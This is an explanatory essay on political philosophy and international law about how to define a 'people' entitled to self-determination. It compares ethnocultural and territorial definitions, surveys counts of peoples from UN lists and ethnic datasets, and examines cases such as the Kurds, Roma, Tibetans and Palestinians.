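Margalit and Raz call a group with these features an encompassing group. Their argument that such a group may have a right to its own state has five premises:

1. People live well by succeeding in worthwhile activities and relationships, and their culture supplies most of these. If the culture decays, or others discriminate against it, its members have fewer and worse options.
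2. People's self-respect depends partly on the respect that others show their group.
3. The prosperity and dignity of an encompassing group therefore matter greatly to its members' well-being.
4. In the world as it is, some of these groups cannot prosper or win respect without a government of their own.
5. The members are best placed to judge whether their group is in this position, and no impartial tribunal exists that could judge for them and enforce its decision.

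Margalit and Raz conclude that an encompassing group that forms a substantial majority in a territory should decide whether that territory becomes a state. An overwhelming majority must want independence, and must want it for the sake of the group's culture and self-respect, so Katanga could not secede to keep its uranium mines to itself. The new state must also be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone in it and must limit the damage to other countries. The group cannot decide on its own to join another state.

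This conclusion mixes the two definitions, because a cultural group holds the right but decides for everyone in a territory. In Colony T, group B makes up 40 per cent of the population, so it could not decide for the whole colony. But if B shares its border district with 50,000 members of A, it makes up 89 per cent of the district. It could make the district independent, and those 50,000 people would have to go with it.

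### Objections to Margalit and Raz

The fourth premise, that some groups need their own government, is the weakest step in the argument from culture to statehood. Margalit and Raz themselves reject the claim that a group needs its own state to express its identity, since members of several nations can compete peacefully within one political system. They also accept that persecution is neither sufficient nor necessary to establish a need for independence. Independence might bring economic decline or disorder and leave the group's members worse off.

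A group can govern some of its own affairs without independence. Quebec, for example, has required most immigrants' children to attend French-language schools since 1977 while remaining part of Canada. Patten (2015) argues in *Self-Determination for National Minorities* that a national minority should have its own democratic institutions, usually through a region where it is the majority, and that secession might be an appropriate remedy if the state persistently and unjustifiably refuses. The premises about well-being and self-respect support this conclusion better than they support a general right to choose independence.

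The fifth premise makes the group a judge in its own cause. Margalit and Raz concede this is a problem, because the group's interests may conflict with those of its neighbours and of its own members, such as women in a culture that oppresses them. They write that an impartial tribunal would be "a far superior solution", and that they let the group decide only because no such tribunal exists or is likely to. If one did exist, their argument would give the group a strong claim to be heard but not the right to decide.

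The argument also depends on groups being separate enough to rule themselves. Margalit and Raz note that many people belong to more than one encompassing group, and that some religions and social classes also have the six features. This difficulty is central to Young's *Self-Determination as Non-Domination* (2005). She observes that most sizeable territories contain several peoples, scattered among one another in towns, villages and neighbourhoods, and that some individuals identify with more than one. She thinks a theory of self-determination should not assume that peoples are separable.

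The condition that the group be a substantial majority is meant for mixed areas, where it stops a small group from taking a territory inhabited mostly by others. Margalit and Raz admit that it cannot prevent every new minority. Under this condition, a group such as the Roma, who are not a majority in any sizeable region, has interests that others should consider but no right to decide.

A rule that gives territory to a majority also gives people a reason to create one. Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable, although no major theorist supports such transfers. A defender of these theories could deny the right to secede to any group that gained its majority by expelling others. Margalit and Raz hold that an unjustly expelled group keeps its right to the land, though they accept that its claim eventually lapses, to protect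 later inhabitants who did nothing wrong. They give no time limit, so their theory would favour the Sahrawi refugees for now, but it is unclear for how long. Lister's objection seems the most serious, because the people harmed by a mistake would be those with the least say in the decision.

### National identity, trust and land

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, defends the claims of nations on different grounds. By a nation he means people who identify with one another through shared cultural values, symbols and a history of living together, usually in a place they regard as home, and who value their association. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, sets out three strengths of the nationalist view:

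1. Self-determination needs a group that can act together and whose members see its decisions as partly their own. A shared national identity makes this possible.
2. Self-determination in its strongest form requires democracy, and democracy requires people to trust one another enough to accept decisions they dislike. Nationality helps to create this trust.
3. A nation that has lived on a piece of land and developed it has a claim to govern it, so nationality also indicates which territory the group should have.

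Miller sees problems with each of these. The Kurds could be one nation or an ethnic group spread across four nations. Recent immigrants may not identify with the nation, yet others will treat them as joint authors of policies they oppose. Neighbouring nations may have good historical claims to the same borderland, and treating the border as a matter of national pride makes compromise harder. He thinks these problems can be solved, but he does not solve them there.

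The argument from trust has the most empirical support. Miller cites research on large, diverse societies which finds that a shared national identity helps people trust each other and their institutions, although researchers dispute exactly how. But it is not clear that this favours an ethnocultural definition, because governments have often created a national identity after drawing the borders. In the 1860s millions of French citizens spoke no French, and within two or three generations schools, railways and military service had made most of their descendants French in language and loyalty. If trust can develop within existing borders in this way, the argument gives a state a reason to build a common identity among its inhabitants, as a supporter of the territorial definition would recommend. Breton or Basque may disappear as a result, which Margalit and Raz would count as a serious loss.

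Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, rejects the nationalist view because, she argues, citizens from other cultures lack a full stake in a government that belongs to one culture. She thinks the state should support several cultures, for example through bilingual schools and an official history that includes them all. *Territorial Conflict and Territorial Rights*, an article on Crimea, accepts that governments would be prudent to consider the wishes of cultural nations when they revise borders, but denies that the cultural nation is the only proper unit of self-determination.

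Margaret Moore, a Canadian political philosopher, tries to keep the appeal to identity while dropping culture. In *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), she defines a people as a group whose members see themselves as engaged in a common political project, can sustain political institutions, and have a history of political cooperation. In her view, their claim to land comes from the lives they have built in a particular place. The account fits Northern Ireland well, where unionists and nationalists speak the same language, watch the same television and live in similar houses, but disagree about which political community they belong to. However, the two groups also live in the same towns, and while Moore's definition can identify two peoples in Belfast, it doesn't explain how both could govern the city.

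### People who live side by side

The main philosophical defence of the territorial definition starts with neighbours who may dislike each other. It draws on the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who argued in the 1790s that people have a duty to live under common laws. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, applied Kant's argument to self-determination in two papers, *Two Conceptions of Self-Determination* (2010) and *The Principle of Proximity* (2011). The argument runs roughly as follows:

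1. People who live close together cannot avoid dealing with one another, and they will disagree about land, property and much else.
2. Without a common authority, each side enforces its own view of what is just, and nobody's rights are secure.
3. Everyone therefore has a duty to share a legal system with the people they cannot avoid, and others may compel anyone who refuses.
4. This duty comes from living nearby. It does not depend on a common language, religion or history, and it matters most among people who are likely to fight.
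5. The people who have the disputes have their own view of how to settle them, and an outside power that imposes a solution fails to respect this.

Waldron concludes that the people of each territory have a right to work out their own constitution and laws without outside interference. He recognises that neighbours often come to share a culture, so the two definitions may identify similar groups in practice. But he treats the shared culture as a by-product that does not give a group this right.

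The argument for the territorial definition is strongest in places like Bosnia, where three groups shared the same towns. Separating them would not have ended their disputes over houses and farmland, and it would have left them without a common court to settle those disputes. Margalit and Raz have no comparable account of what neighbours owe each other when no group is a large majority.

Kant's argument from proximity is much less useful for drawing borders. Miller imagines a world of small, widely separated islands whose inhabitants rarely meet. Kant's argument would easily identify the peoples there, but real populations run into each other, and where they are separate, a border is often the cause. *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) argues that nearness is a matter of degree and so cannot divide the world into peoples. People also now affect each other at great distances, which is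 why Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, treats nearness as an outdated guide to who should vote together.

The territorial definition in international law does not group people by how near they live to each other. The Bakongo of northern Angola live closer to Bakongo villages across the Congolese border than to Angola's southern provinces, but the colonial boundary makes them one people with the southerners and a different people from their neighbours. A defender can reply that Kant requires people to uphold whatever working state they have, wherever its border runs. That is a reason not to destroy a legal order, but borders can change without destroying one. When Norway separated peacefully from Sweden in 1905, both countries still had working courts.

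### Conquest and colonial rule

Many of those borders came from conquest, which is a serious problem for a theory that requires people to respect them. Miller explains that, for Kant, how a state came into being does not matter once it provides law. On this view, an empire that conquers a country and governs it by decent laws would seem to acquire the right to rule it. Kant did not accept this result. He condemned rulers who acquired other states by inheritance, purchase or gift, and compared a state to a tree with its own roots.

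Waldron considers Portuguese rule in Mozambique a violation of self-determination. Miller asks how he can know that Mozambique was a separate territory and not a remote district of Portugal. Cultural difference would be an obvious answer, but Waldron has excluded it. Separation by sea cannot be enough, because then Athens could not govern Crete. Nor can lack of democracy, since Waldron allows that a self-determining people may have an undemocratic government. That leaves only the fifth premise, which Miller doubts can explain the violation. If independence lets a local majority dominate a local minority, he sees no reason to think that the minority receives more respect than it did under the empire.

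The salt-water thesis may depend on culture more than its supporters admit. Patten points out that colonial boundaries alone did not create a right to independence, because a district inside the metropole with the same kind of boundary had no such right. A plausible explanation for why colonies had the right is that their populations differed socially and culturally from their rulers. Resolution 1541 explicitly made this difference one of its tests.

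Conquest is also a problem for the ethnocultural definition, because many nations gained their historic homelands by conquest, as the English did in England and the Turks did in Anatolia. If old conquests invalidate borders, they also invalidate many claims to homelands. Both definitions need a rule for when a past conquest no longer matters.

### Secession only as a remedy

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan offers a way to condemn most empires without deciding who counts as a people. As Stilz describes his theory, a state may rule a territory if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone there, by means that respect those rights. The rights include life, physical security, subsistence, equality before the law and freedom from persecution. Nobody may break away unilaterally from a state that meets this standard.

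Buchanan calls this a remedial theory. According to *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007), he contrasts it with primary right theories, which allow some groups to secede without having suffered any injustice, and he denies that even nations have such a right. In 2004 he listed three injustices that would justify secession:

1. Large-scale and persistent violations of basic human rights.
2. The unjust seizure of a legitimate state's territory.
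3. Serious and persistent violations by the state of an agreement that gave a region autonomy.

His case for this limit is mostly practical. He argues that if any region with a separatist majority could leave, governments would have a reason to refuse their regions autonomy, because autonomy makes leaving easier. His theory resembles the Canadian court's reasoning on Quebec, but its list of grounds for secession is longer and clearer. The theory does not define a people, since any group can be the victim of an injustice. In practice it favours the territorial definition, because the existing state's whole population keeps the right to decide unless someone has committed a grave wrong.

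Stilz tests Buchanan's theory against the history of colonial rule. The theory explains why King Leopold of Belgium had no right to rule the Congo, where up to half of the population died under his regime. But from the late nineteenth century, reformers tried to abolish forced labour and other abuses without ending colonial rule, and the League of Nations' mandates had the same aim. If such a reform had succeeded and a foreign governor had protected everyone's basic rights, Buchanan's theory would have given the colony no claim to independence. Stilz thinks most people would still see something wrong with such rule. Buchanan adds that a state is not legitimate if it was created by unjustly destroying a legitimate one, but he suggests ignoring takeovers before 1945, and nearly all colonies date from before then.

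Patten uses New Caledonia as a present-day test. Many observers would say that its inhabitants have a basic right to choose its political status even if France governs it democratically. Anyone who agrees must think that something other than oppression can create this right.

Buchanan's standard also allows a permanent majority to rule a permanent minority, provided that it respects basic rights. He considered allowing secession when a group is always outvoted on its fundamental values, or when the state systematically transfers its resources to others. He concluded that international law should recognise neither ground, because governments have no agreed standard for judging such complaints. This leaves out minorities like Ireland, which elected 105 of the 707 members of the British parliament in 1918. Miller doubts that Irish republicans at that time could have shown persistent violations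 of human rights, although British policy had contributed to mass starvation in the previous century.

He adds that holding only 105 of 707 seats cannot itself have been the injustice to Ireland, since any region of England was also in a minority. In his view, Ireland was different because most of its people had an Irish and explicitly anti-British political identity. This is a strong case for taking identity seriously, but Ireland also differed in a way that does not require anyone to define a nation. Voters in Yorkshire belonged to parties that sometimes won, while Irish nationalists usually lost on the question they cared about most. Researchers could use voting records to identify a permanent minority without asking about language or descent, though someone would still have to choose which region's records to examine.

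### Shared institutions and the lives built around them

Anna Stilz, an American political philosopher, looks for a reason, independent of nationality, to object to a well-run empire. Her earlier work, which Miller quotes and criticises, starts from the idea that people plan their lives around the places where they have their homes, jobs, friends and places of worship. She argues that this gives them a claim to go on living there, which she calls a right of occupancy, if they did not take the land wrongfully. A state gains its claim to territory by representing the people who have this right and giving them a common system of law, so its claim depends on theirs.

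On this view, living under a state can turn unrelated individuals into a people. If the United States annexed Canada and gave Canadians full citizenship, it would still wrong them, because they had worked together for generations to shape their own institutions, whether or not they shared a culture. The account suits the territorial definition, and unlike Waldron's, it can explain what is wrong with annexation.

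Miller objects that defining a people by political cooperation favours groups that already have states. But Scots and Catalans have long cooperated through regional institutions, and national liberation movements require cooperation too. Stilz answered that members of an established state have legitimate expectations that it will continue, but Miller notes that the citizens of a colonial empire also had such expectations.

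Stilz has since widened her account. She distinguishes people's interest as "takers", who benefit from good institutions, from their interest as "makers", who help to create them. A benevolent empire could serve the first interest while frustrating the second. The right to vote serves the second interest, but she thinks it is not enough. In her view, colonised peoples lacked the chance to cooperate in institutions that they could reasonably affirm as their own. She also denies that conquest alone explains the wrong of colonialism, since France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century and nobody thinks it must now release them.

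A persistently alienated group can therefore have a claim even against a state that treats it justly, and Stilz includes Scotland and Quebec among the possible cases. The claim can justify imposing only moderate burdens on others, and federalism or devolution might satisfy it. Stilz does not say that alienated groups may secede unilaterally.

Miller argues that this gives up the territorial theory. If people may refuse one reasonably just state because they would prefer another, any geographically concentrated group can do so, and Kant's duty to share laws with one's neighbours no longer binds them to the state. Stilz replies that only groups with a territory and broadly representative practices qualify, but Miller answers that theorists who base the state on consent impose similar conditions. He also doubts her explanation of the Scottish case. In surveys, Scots express much the same political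 values as people in northern England, and the main disagreement is about whether Scotland should govern itself.

Miller seems right that Stilz has moved towards a theory based on the group's will, which was also one part of the UNESCO experts' test. But this may be a strength, because her revised account explains why people objected to colonial rule even when it was orderly, and it can be applied without deciding whether Scots differ culturally from the English. It still needs a way to determine which territory's inhabitants should be asked.

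### Who may vote on who may vote

Jennings objected that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. Political theorists call the general form of this objection the boundary problem. The American theorist Frederick Whelan gave the classic statement of it in 1983, concluding that no democratic procedure can settle who belongs to the group that votes. Margalit and Raz raise the same problem when they ask what the relevant democratic unit is.

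The territorial definition needs some way to choose the territory, and a vote within a territory cannot show that it was the right one to choose. In the 1918 election, Sinn Féin, which wanted an Irish republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Parties opposed to a republic had a large majority in the United Kingdom as a whole. They also won most of the seats in the six north-eastern counties that later became Northern Ireland, though nationalists were the majority in two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone. The result therefore reverses with each larger or smaller territory.

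The ethnocultural definition has the same difficulty in deciding who is a member. Margalit and Raz hold that belonging depends partly on recognition by other members, so someone must already have identified those members. When the Santa Clara Pueblo excluded Julia Martinez's daughters, only people whose membership nobody disputed had a say. A vote that included the daughters and others like them might have gone differently.

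Some theorists would let any group in any area vote on leaving a state, and then let any smaller area within that area vote on leaving the new state. This avoids choosing a single unit in advance, but whoever proposes the first vote still draws its boundary and can choose one that gives them a majority. Margalit and Raz ask why one part should have a veto and not another, and whether everyone whose surname begins with "g" and ends with "e" would count as a part.

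Another approach is to give a vote to everyone a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible option could affect. In Colony T, the inhabitants of N would be entitled to vote on whether T's border district joins N, and the neighbours of both countries might be too.

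A narrower rule gives a say to everyone whom a law coerces. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that this includes outsiders, because a state uses force against foreigners at its border. Nationalists try to solve the boundary problem by pointing to a nation that existed before politics, but Abizadeh argued in 2012 that culture has no clear boundaries, so they tend to fall back on descent. He concludes that the people, in principle, has no boundary. This is too demanding a rule for deciding who votes on Greenland's future, but it gives Greenlanders and Danes a reason to explain their borders to others.

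The boundary problem does not make both definitions arbitrary. Margalit and Raz point out that democracies already rely on principles no vote established when they decide which procedure to use for which question. A supporter of either definition must therefore give a reason that does not depend on the people having chosen that definition. Well-being, peace and existing cooperation can all be such reasons, and they sometimes point to different groups.

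### Koskenniemi on the two uses of self-determination

In "National Self-Determination Today", published in 1994 while Yugoslavia was breaking up, the lawyer Martti Koskenniemi argued that international law has not managed to choose between the two definitions because self-determination both supports the state and undermines it. It supports the state because a government's authority over its territory is easiest to justify if the people there govern themselves through that government. It undermines the state because any group that does not feel represented by the government can use the same principle to reject its authority.

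Koskenniemi connects these uses to two pictures of political community. In the first, which he associates with Thomas Hobbes, people need a state to protect them from disorder, and a nation is the population that shares the state's procedures. In the second, associated with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a state deserves loyalty only if it expresses a genuine community that exists apart from it. Waldron's view is close to the first and Miller's to the second.

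He thinks that neither view can replace the other. The first alone does not explain why an orderly empire should give up its colonies, and the second alone offers no way to stop each new state from breaking up in turn and depends on somebody's judgment about which communities are genuine. The safeguard clause of 1970 shows this tension, since it protects the unity of a state only if its government represents the whole people.

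This account persuasively explains why lawyers can argue for or against almost any secession in the same language, but it does not make all their arguments equally good. The case for Bangladesh, whose elected majority faced military repression, was better than the case for Katanga, which wanted to keep control of its mines. Someone who accepts both pictures of the state can still see the difference.

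### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could in principle settle much of this dispute. Miller thinks that democracies work better when citizens already share an identity, while Waldron doubts that trust must come before common laws. Both are claims about how societies behave, as is the claim that some cultures decline without their own state even when they have autonomy. Lister's objection rests on a prediction about what majorities would do under a rule that rewarded them with territory, and Buchanan's rests on one about how governments would treat their regions. The studies of inherited borders and war bear on these predictions only indirectly, because international law has never given groups a general right to secede. Ethiopia's 1995 constitution does give each of the country's peoples a right to secede, but a single country cannot show how governments in general would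 respond.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. If a foreign government protects a group's rights, taxes its members fairly and leaves their culture alone, but they still want independence, Buchanan gives them no right to it. Stilz gives them a claim of some weight because they did not help to make the institutions they live under, and Miller gives them a claim if they are a nation. These theorists disagree about whether being governed well by others is a loss and, if so, how large. They also disagree about whether a person's inherited culture should affect political rights, how long a wrongful conquest should count against later generations, and how much a new minority should have to bear so that a larger group can govern itself.

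A dispute over whether a group suffers oppression usually involves both facts and values. Margalit and Raz hold that a group that wrongly feels persecuted may suffer many of the harms of real persecution, so its feelings are evidence about its well-being even when its beliefs are false. Buchanan would check the group's treatment against a list of rights. Margalit and Raz could agree with Buchanan on what the government had done and how the group's members felt, and still disagree with him about whether the group may secede.

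## Who counts as a people under each definition

There are about 210 peoples worldwide under the territorial definition. Under the ethnocultural definition, there are several hundred or several thousand, depending on who makes the list and for what purpose. Philosophers test their theories on a few familiar places, such as Ireland, Quebec and Scotland, rather than on the whole world.

### The territorial count

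The UN has 193 member states and lists 17 non-self-governing territories. If each has one people, there are 210 peoples. Palestine, Kosovo, Taiwan and Somaliland are neither members nor on the list, but including such disputed cases would add only a handful.

The United Nations reports that 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories when it was founded in 1945. According to UN News' *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (2026), nearly two million people live in the 17 that remain. The populations listed in the United Nations' *Non-Self-Governing Territories*, which date from different years, add up to about 1.75 million.

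| Territory | Administering state | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn | Britain | 42 |
| Tokelau | New Zealand | 1,647 |
| Falkland Islands | Britain | 3,662 |
| Montserrat | Britain | 4,433 |
| Saint Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha | Britain | 5,146 |
| Anguilla | Britain | 15,899 |
| British Virgin Islands | Britain | 33,595 |
| Gibraltar | Britain | 34,003 |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | Britain | 49,309 |
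| American Samoa | United States | 49,710 |
| Bermuda | Britain | 63,982 |
| Cayman Islands | Britain | 71,105 |
| United States Virgin Islands | United States | 105,413 |
| Guam | United States | 153,836 |
| New Caledonia | France | 268,500 |
| French Polynesia | France | 279,550 |
| Western Sahara | None named | 612,000 |

Five of these territories have fewer inhabitants than Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 and is one of the smallest member states. Pitcairn is on the list because Britain offered in 1946 to report on a group of Pacific territories that included it. Its 42 people have the same right to self-determination as the population of any larger colony. According to the United Nations' *Pitcairn*, the island has an exclusive economic zone of 800,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Turkey.

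Western Sahara accounts for more than a third of the total, but that figure covers everyone living there, so it includes Moroccan settlers and leaves out the Sahrawi refugees in Algeria.

### Counts of ethnic groups

The UN keeps no list of ethnocultural peoples. Researchers who study economic growth and civil war needed lists of ethnic groups, so they made their own.

In *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World* (2003), the American political scientist James Fearon wanted to list the groups that people would name if a pollster asked them for the main ethnic groups in their country. He could not afford the survey, so he worked from the CIA's World Factbook, encyclopedias and specialist studies. He kept groups that made up at least 1 per cent of a country's population in the early 1990s, and left out countries with fewer than half a million people. His list has 822 groups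 in 160 countries.

The average country on Fearon's list has about five ethnic groups. Sub-Saharan Africa has about a quarter of the countries but 43 per cent of the groups. The territorial and ethnocultural definitions come close to agreeing only in the 18 per cent of countries where one group makes up at least nine-tenths of the population, and even there the group may extend across the border.

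*Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* describes the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which includes a group if at least one organisation has claimed to represent it in national politics or if the state discriminates politically against its members. The dataset lists 819 such groups between 1946 and 2013. This total is close to Fearon's mostly by chance, because he selected groups by size and the dataset selects them by political relevance.

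Both lists count a group once in each country where it lives. In the Ethnic Power Relations data, 418 of the 819 groups have kin in another country, and these form 149 cross-border groups. Counting each cross-border group once reduces the total to about 550. This total is closer to the ethnocultural definition, which ignores borders, but groups are matched by name, so the Arabs of many states count as a single people.

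An older project, Minorities at Risk, covered at most 342 groups because it looked for disadvantaged or politically active ones and left out most majorities. Its successor, AMAR, drops the political condition. According to CIDCM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, AMAR includes groups that are socially relevant, meaning that people notice the ethnic distinction and act on it. Birnir (2018) puts AMAR's total at 1,202 groups.

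*SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, 2018) counts self-determination movements instead. It includes a group once an organisation demands more self-rule for it, from regional autonomy to independence. Feeling separate is not enough, so the Bosniaks of Yugoslavia appear only from May 1990, when a party formed to represent them. The dataset lists 464 movements between 1945 and 2012, of which 327 were still active in 2012. It excludes colonial liberation movements, so it overlaps little with the UN's list. An update, *SDM 2.0*, lists 502 movements in 124 countries up to 2020.

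Counting peoples by language gives the highest total. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living ones. "Living" includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, if a community still identifies with them, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages*. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* reports that 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, while endangered languages often have fewer than 1,000 users.

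| Count | What qualifies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| UN members and listed territories | A seat at the UN or a place on the General Assembly's list | 210 |
| *SDM 2.0* | An organised demand for more self-rule, 1945–2020 | 502 |
| Ethnic Power Relations | Political representation or discrimination, 1946–2013 | 819 |
| Fearon | At least 1 per cent of a country's population | 822 |
| AMAR | Social relevance | 1,202 |
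| Ethnologue | A living language | 7,170 |

### Why the totals differ so much

Fearon's list of ethnic groups includes only those that make up at least 1 per cent of a country's population. Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages, but Fearon found no ethnic group there that large, so his list gives it none. In the early 1990s, a group needed more than eight million members to qualify in India, but only about 16,000 in Estonia. The Ellice Islanders obtained their own state, Tuvalu, partly because they differed culturally from the Gilbertese, but they are missing from the list because Tuvalu is too small.

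A political test excludes groups that have made no demands, so its result depends on whether groups are free to make them. Sambanis and colleagues counted five movements in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and 68 in 1991. The languages and customs of the 63 additional groups had hardly changed in that time, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made it much safer to organise.

Researchers must also decide at what level to count groups. Fearon asks whether Somalia has one ethnic group or several, based on its clans. Soviet ethnographers in the 1960s saw a homogeneous nation, whereas scholars trying to explain the civil war of the 1990s were tempted to see a country divided by clan. Botswana has a similar structure, with eight Tswana subtribes, but people usually call it homogeneous because it prospered. Agatha Hultquist and her fellow compilers of AMAR also found choosing a level one of their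 main difficulties.

Fearon worried that researchers would choose the level of ethnic grouping that suited their theory. Governments and separatists have an even stronger reason to do so. When the Endorois asked for their land back, Kenya described them as one clan of a larger tribe.

None of these lists comes close to applying the UNESCO experts' test, which requires both shared features and a will to be a people. Language is only one shared feature, and the movements data include only groups that want more self-rule, which leaves out peoples who already have states, such as the Danes and the Japanese. Adding the 327 movements active in 2012 to one main national group for most UN members gives a rough estimate of 500 peoples, or fewer if groups with movements in several countries, such as the Kurds, count only once. This estimate misses groups too frightened to organise.

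### Nine cases

| Case | Territorial verdict | Ethnocultural verdict | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn Islanders | A people | Doubtful, since they are very few and have more kin on Australia's Norfolk Island | The right to choose independence, and claims to a huge area of sea |
| Kurds | Parts of the peoples of Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria | One people | Whether Kurds may choose their own status, separately or together |
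| Roma | Not a people anywhere | A people by UNESCO's criteria, but not by Cristescu's | Whether a people needs land |
| Tibetans | Part of the people of China | A people | Whether rule over a neighbouring land can be colonial |
| Somalis | Parts of the peoples of several states | One people, or several clans | Whether Somalis should unite, and whether Somaliland may leave |
| Palestinians | A people in the occupied territory | A people wherever they live | Whether Palestinians abroad have a say |
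| Greenlanders | A people, as Denmark accepts | A people, or part of a wider Inuit people | Little at present, since nearly nine in ten inhabitants are Inuit |
| Sahrawis | The people of the former Spanish colony | A people, perhaps with kin in Morocco and Mauritania | Who may vote in a referendum |
| Chagossians | Part of the people of Mauritius | A people | Who may decide the future of the islands |

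### The Kurds

Estimates of the number of Kurds start at about 30 million. Most live in a largely continuous region divided among Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they are a minority in all four states. The Treaty of Sèvres, which the victorious Allies imposed on the Ottoman Empire in 1920, held out the possibility of independence for some Kurdish areas. It never came into force, and the treaty that replaced it in 1923 did not mention the Kurds.

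Under the territorial definition, a Kurd in Diyarbakır belongs to the people of Turkey and a Kurd in Erbil to the people of Iraq. Under the ethnocultural definition, they probably belong to the same people, although speakers of Kurmanji and Sorani, the two main forms of Kurdish, often struggle to understand each other. Sambanis and colleagues count the Kurdish movements in Iraq and Turkey separately.

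Separate counting fits what Kurdish leaders have done. In September 2017 the autonomous Kurdish region of Iraq held a referendum on independence, and about 93 per cent of voters said yes. The vote also covered disputed areas such as Kirkuk, where many Arabs and Turkmens live, but it excluded the Kurds of Turkey and Iran. The regional government therefore used a territorial electorate to pursue an ethnocultural claim. Iraq rejected the result, and its forces retook Kirkuk within weeks. Turkey and Iran had opposed the vote because they feared similar demands from their own Kurds.

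### The Roma

About 10 to 12 million Roma live in Europe, but they are not a majority in any sizeable region. The territorial definition cannot count them as a people because it starts from a territory. They also fit poorly in ethnocultural lists. Fearon says a typical ethnic group has or remembers a homeland, and he cites the Roma as an exception. They meet his minimum size in Slovakia and Bulgaria but not in Germany.

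Sambanis and colleagues define self-determination as self-rule within the boundaries of a territory, so a movement for a Romani nation without land cannot qualify. The Ethnic Power Relations researchers likewise do not count bodies such as Serbia's minority councils as regional autonomy, because they represent a group's members and do not govern a place. Such councils may still be the most practical form of self-government for the Roma. They could run schools or cultural programmes for their members, but could hardly run a police force.

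It would be difficult to decide who is a member. Censuses in central Europe record far fewer Roma than researchers estimate, partly because many Roma fear the consequences of declaring their ethnicity. A council elected only by those who register would exclude many of the people with the most reason to want protection.

### Tibetans

China's 2020 census counted about seven million Tibetans. They would easily pass the UNESCO test because they have their own language, script and Buddhist tradition. But they fall below Fearon's minimum because they make up only about half a per cent of China's population. No sea separates Tibet from Beijing, and the General Assembly has never listed Tibet as a non-self-governing territory.

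The Assembly has, however, called the Tibetans a people. Resolution 1723 of December 1961 demanded an end to practices that denied "the Tibetan people" their human rights, including their right to self-determination. The People's Republic of China did not gain its seat at the UN until 1971, and the Assembly has adopted no resolution on Tibet since 1965. If recognition by the Assembly made a group a people, as the listing position holds, the Tibetans would have as good a claim as some groups whose status as peoples nobody now disputes.

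Supporters of Tibet can also argue on territorial grounds that it is an occupied country, because it ran its own affairs from about 1913 until Chinese troops entered in 1950. China replies that Tibet has belonged to it since the thirteenth century. No major power recognised Tibet as an independent state between about 1913 and 1950. This dispute does not depend on how Tibetans differ from other Chinese citizens.

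The two arguments also imply different borders. Fewer than half of China's Tibetans live in the Tibet Autonomous Region, and most of the others live in neighbouring provinces. A border around the region would exclude most Tibetans, while one around all the Tibetan districts would include many Han Chinese and Hui Muslims. The Dalai Lama, who seeks autonomy rather than independence, wants a single administration for all the Tibetan areas, which Beijing refuses.

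### The Palestinians

The UN treated the inhabitants of Palestine as two peoples before it developed the whole-territory rule for colonies. Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate, and by 1947 about a third of the population was Jewish. That year, the General Assembly voted 33 to 13, with 10 abstentions, to recommend dividing the land into an Arab state and a Jewish state. Under the rule the International Court later applied to Mauritius, the whole population of the mandate would have been one people. Most Arab governments demanded a single state partly for that reason.

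The International Court of Justice wrote in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank that the existence of a Palestinian people was "no longer in issue". It noted that Israel had recognised that people in 1993. In July 2024 the Court advised, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. One of its reasons was that Israel was obstructing the Palestinians' self-determination.

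Neither opinion defines who belongs to the Palestinian people. According to official Palestinian figures, there are about 15 million Palestinians, of whom some 5.5 million live in the West Bank and Gaza. Nearly two million are citizens of Israel, and most of the rest live in neighbouring Arab countries. Around 700,000 Israeli settlers live in the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, but hardly anyone counts them as part of the people entitled to decide the territory's future. The territory determines where the right applies, while descent and a shared history mostly determine who holds it, much as the EU judges reasoned about the Sahrawis.

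Palestinian institutions also use both definitions. Only residents of the occupied territory voted in the parliamentary elections of 1996 and 2006, while the Palestinian National Council, the parliament of the Palestine Liberation Organization, has members from the diaspora. A peace agreement that ended the refugees' claim to return might pass in a vote of residents but fail in a vote of all Palestinians.

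### The errors of each definition

The territorial definition excludes the Roma because they are dispersed, and it divides the Kurds among several peoples because borders run through their homeland. Its salt-water version, which counts only overseas territories as colonies, excludes Tibet because no sea separates it from China. The territorial definition also assigns some exiles to the wrong people. For example, it counts Palestinian refugees in Lebanon as part of the Lebanese people because they live there, as many of their families have since 1948. Most of them have no Lebanese citizenship, and neither they nor Lebanon's government regard them as part of the Lebanese people.

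The territorial definition has the great merit of counting nearly everyone once, because nearly everyone lives in exactly one state or territory. The ethnocultural definition can count the same person more than once. In Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia, Sambanis and colleagues list separate movements for the Avars and the Lezgins and another for Dagestanis as a whole, so an Avar may belong to two peoples. The ethnocultural definition can also give different results depending on whether it groups people by language or religion. The Yoruba of Nigeria share a language but include both Christians and Muslims, and their largest religious group practises the same form of Islam as the Hausa in the north. Grouping by religion instead of language would therefore divide the Yoruba and put many of them in one group with the Hausa.

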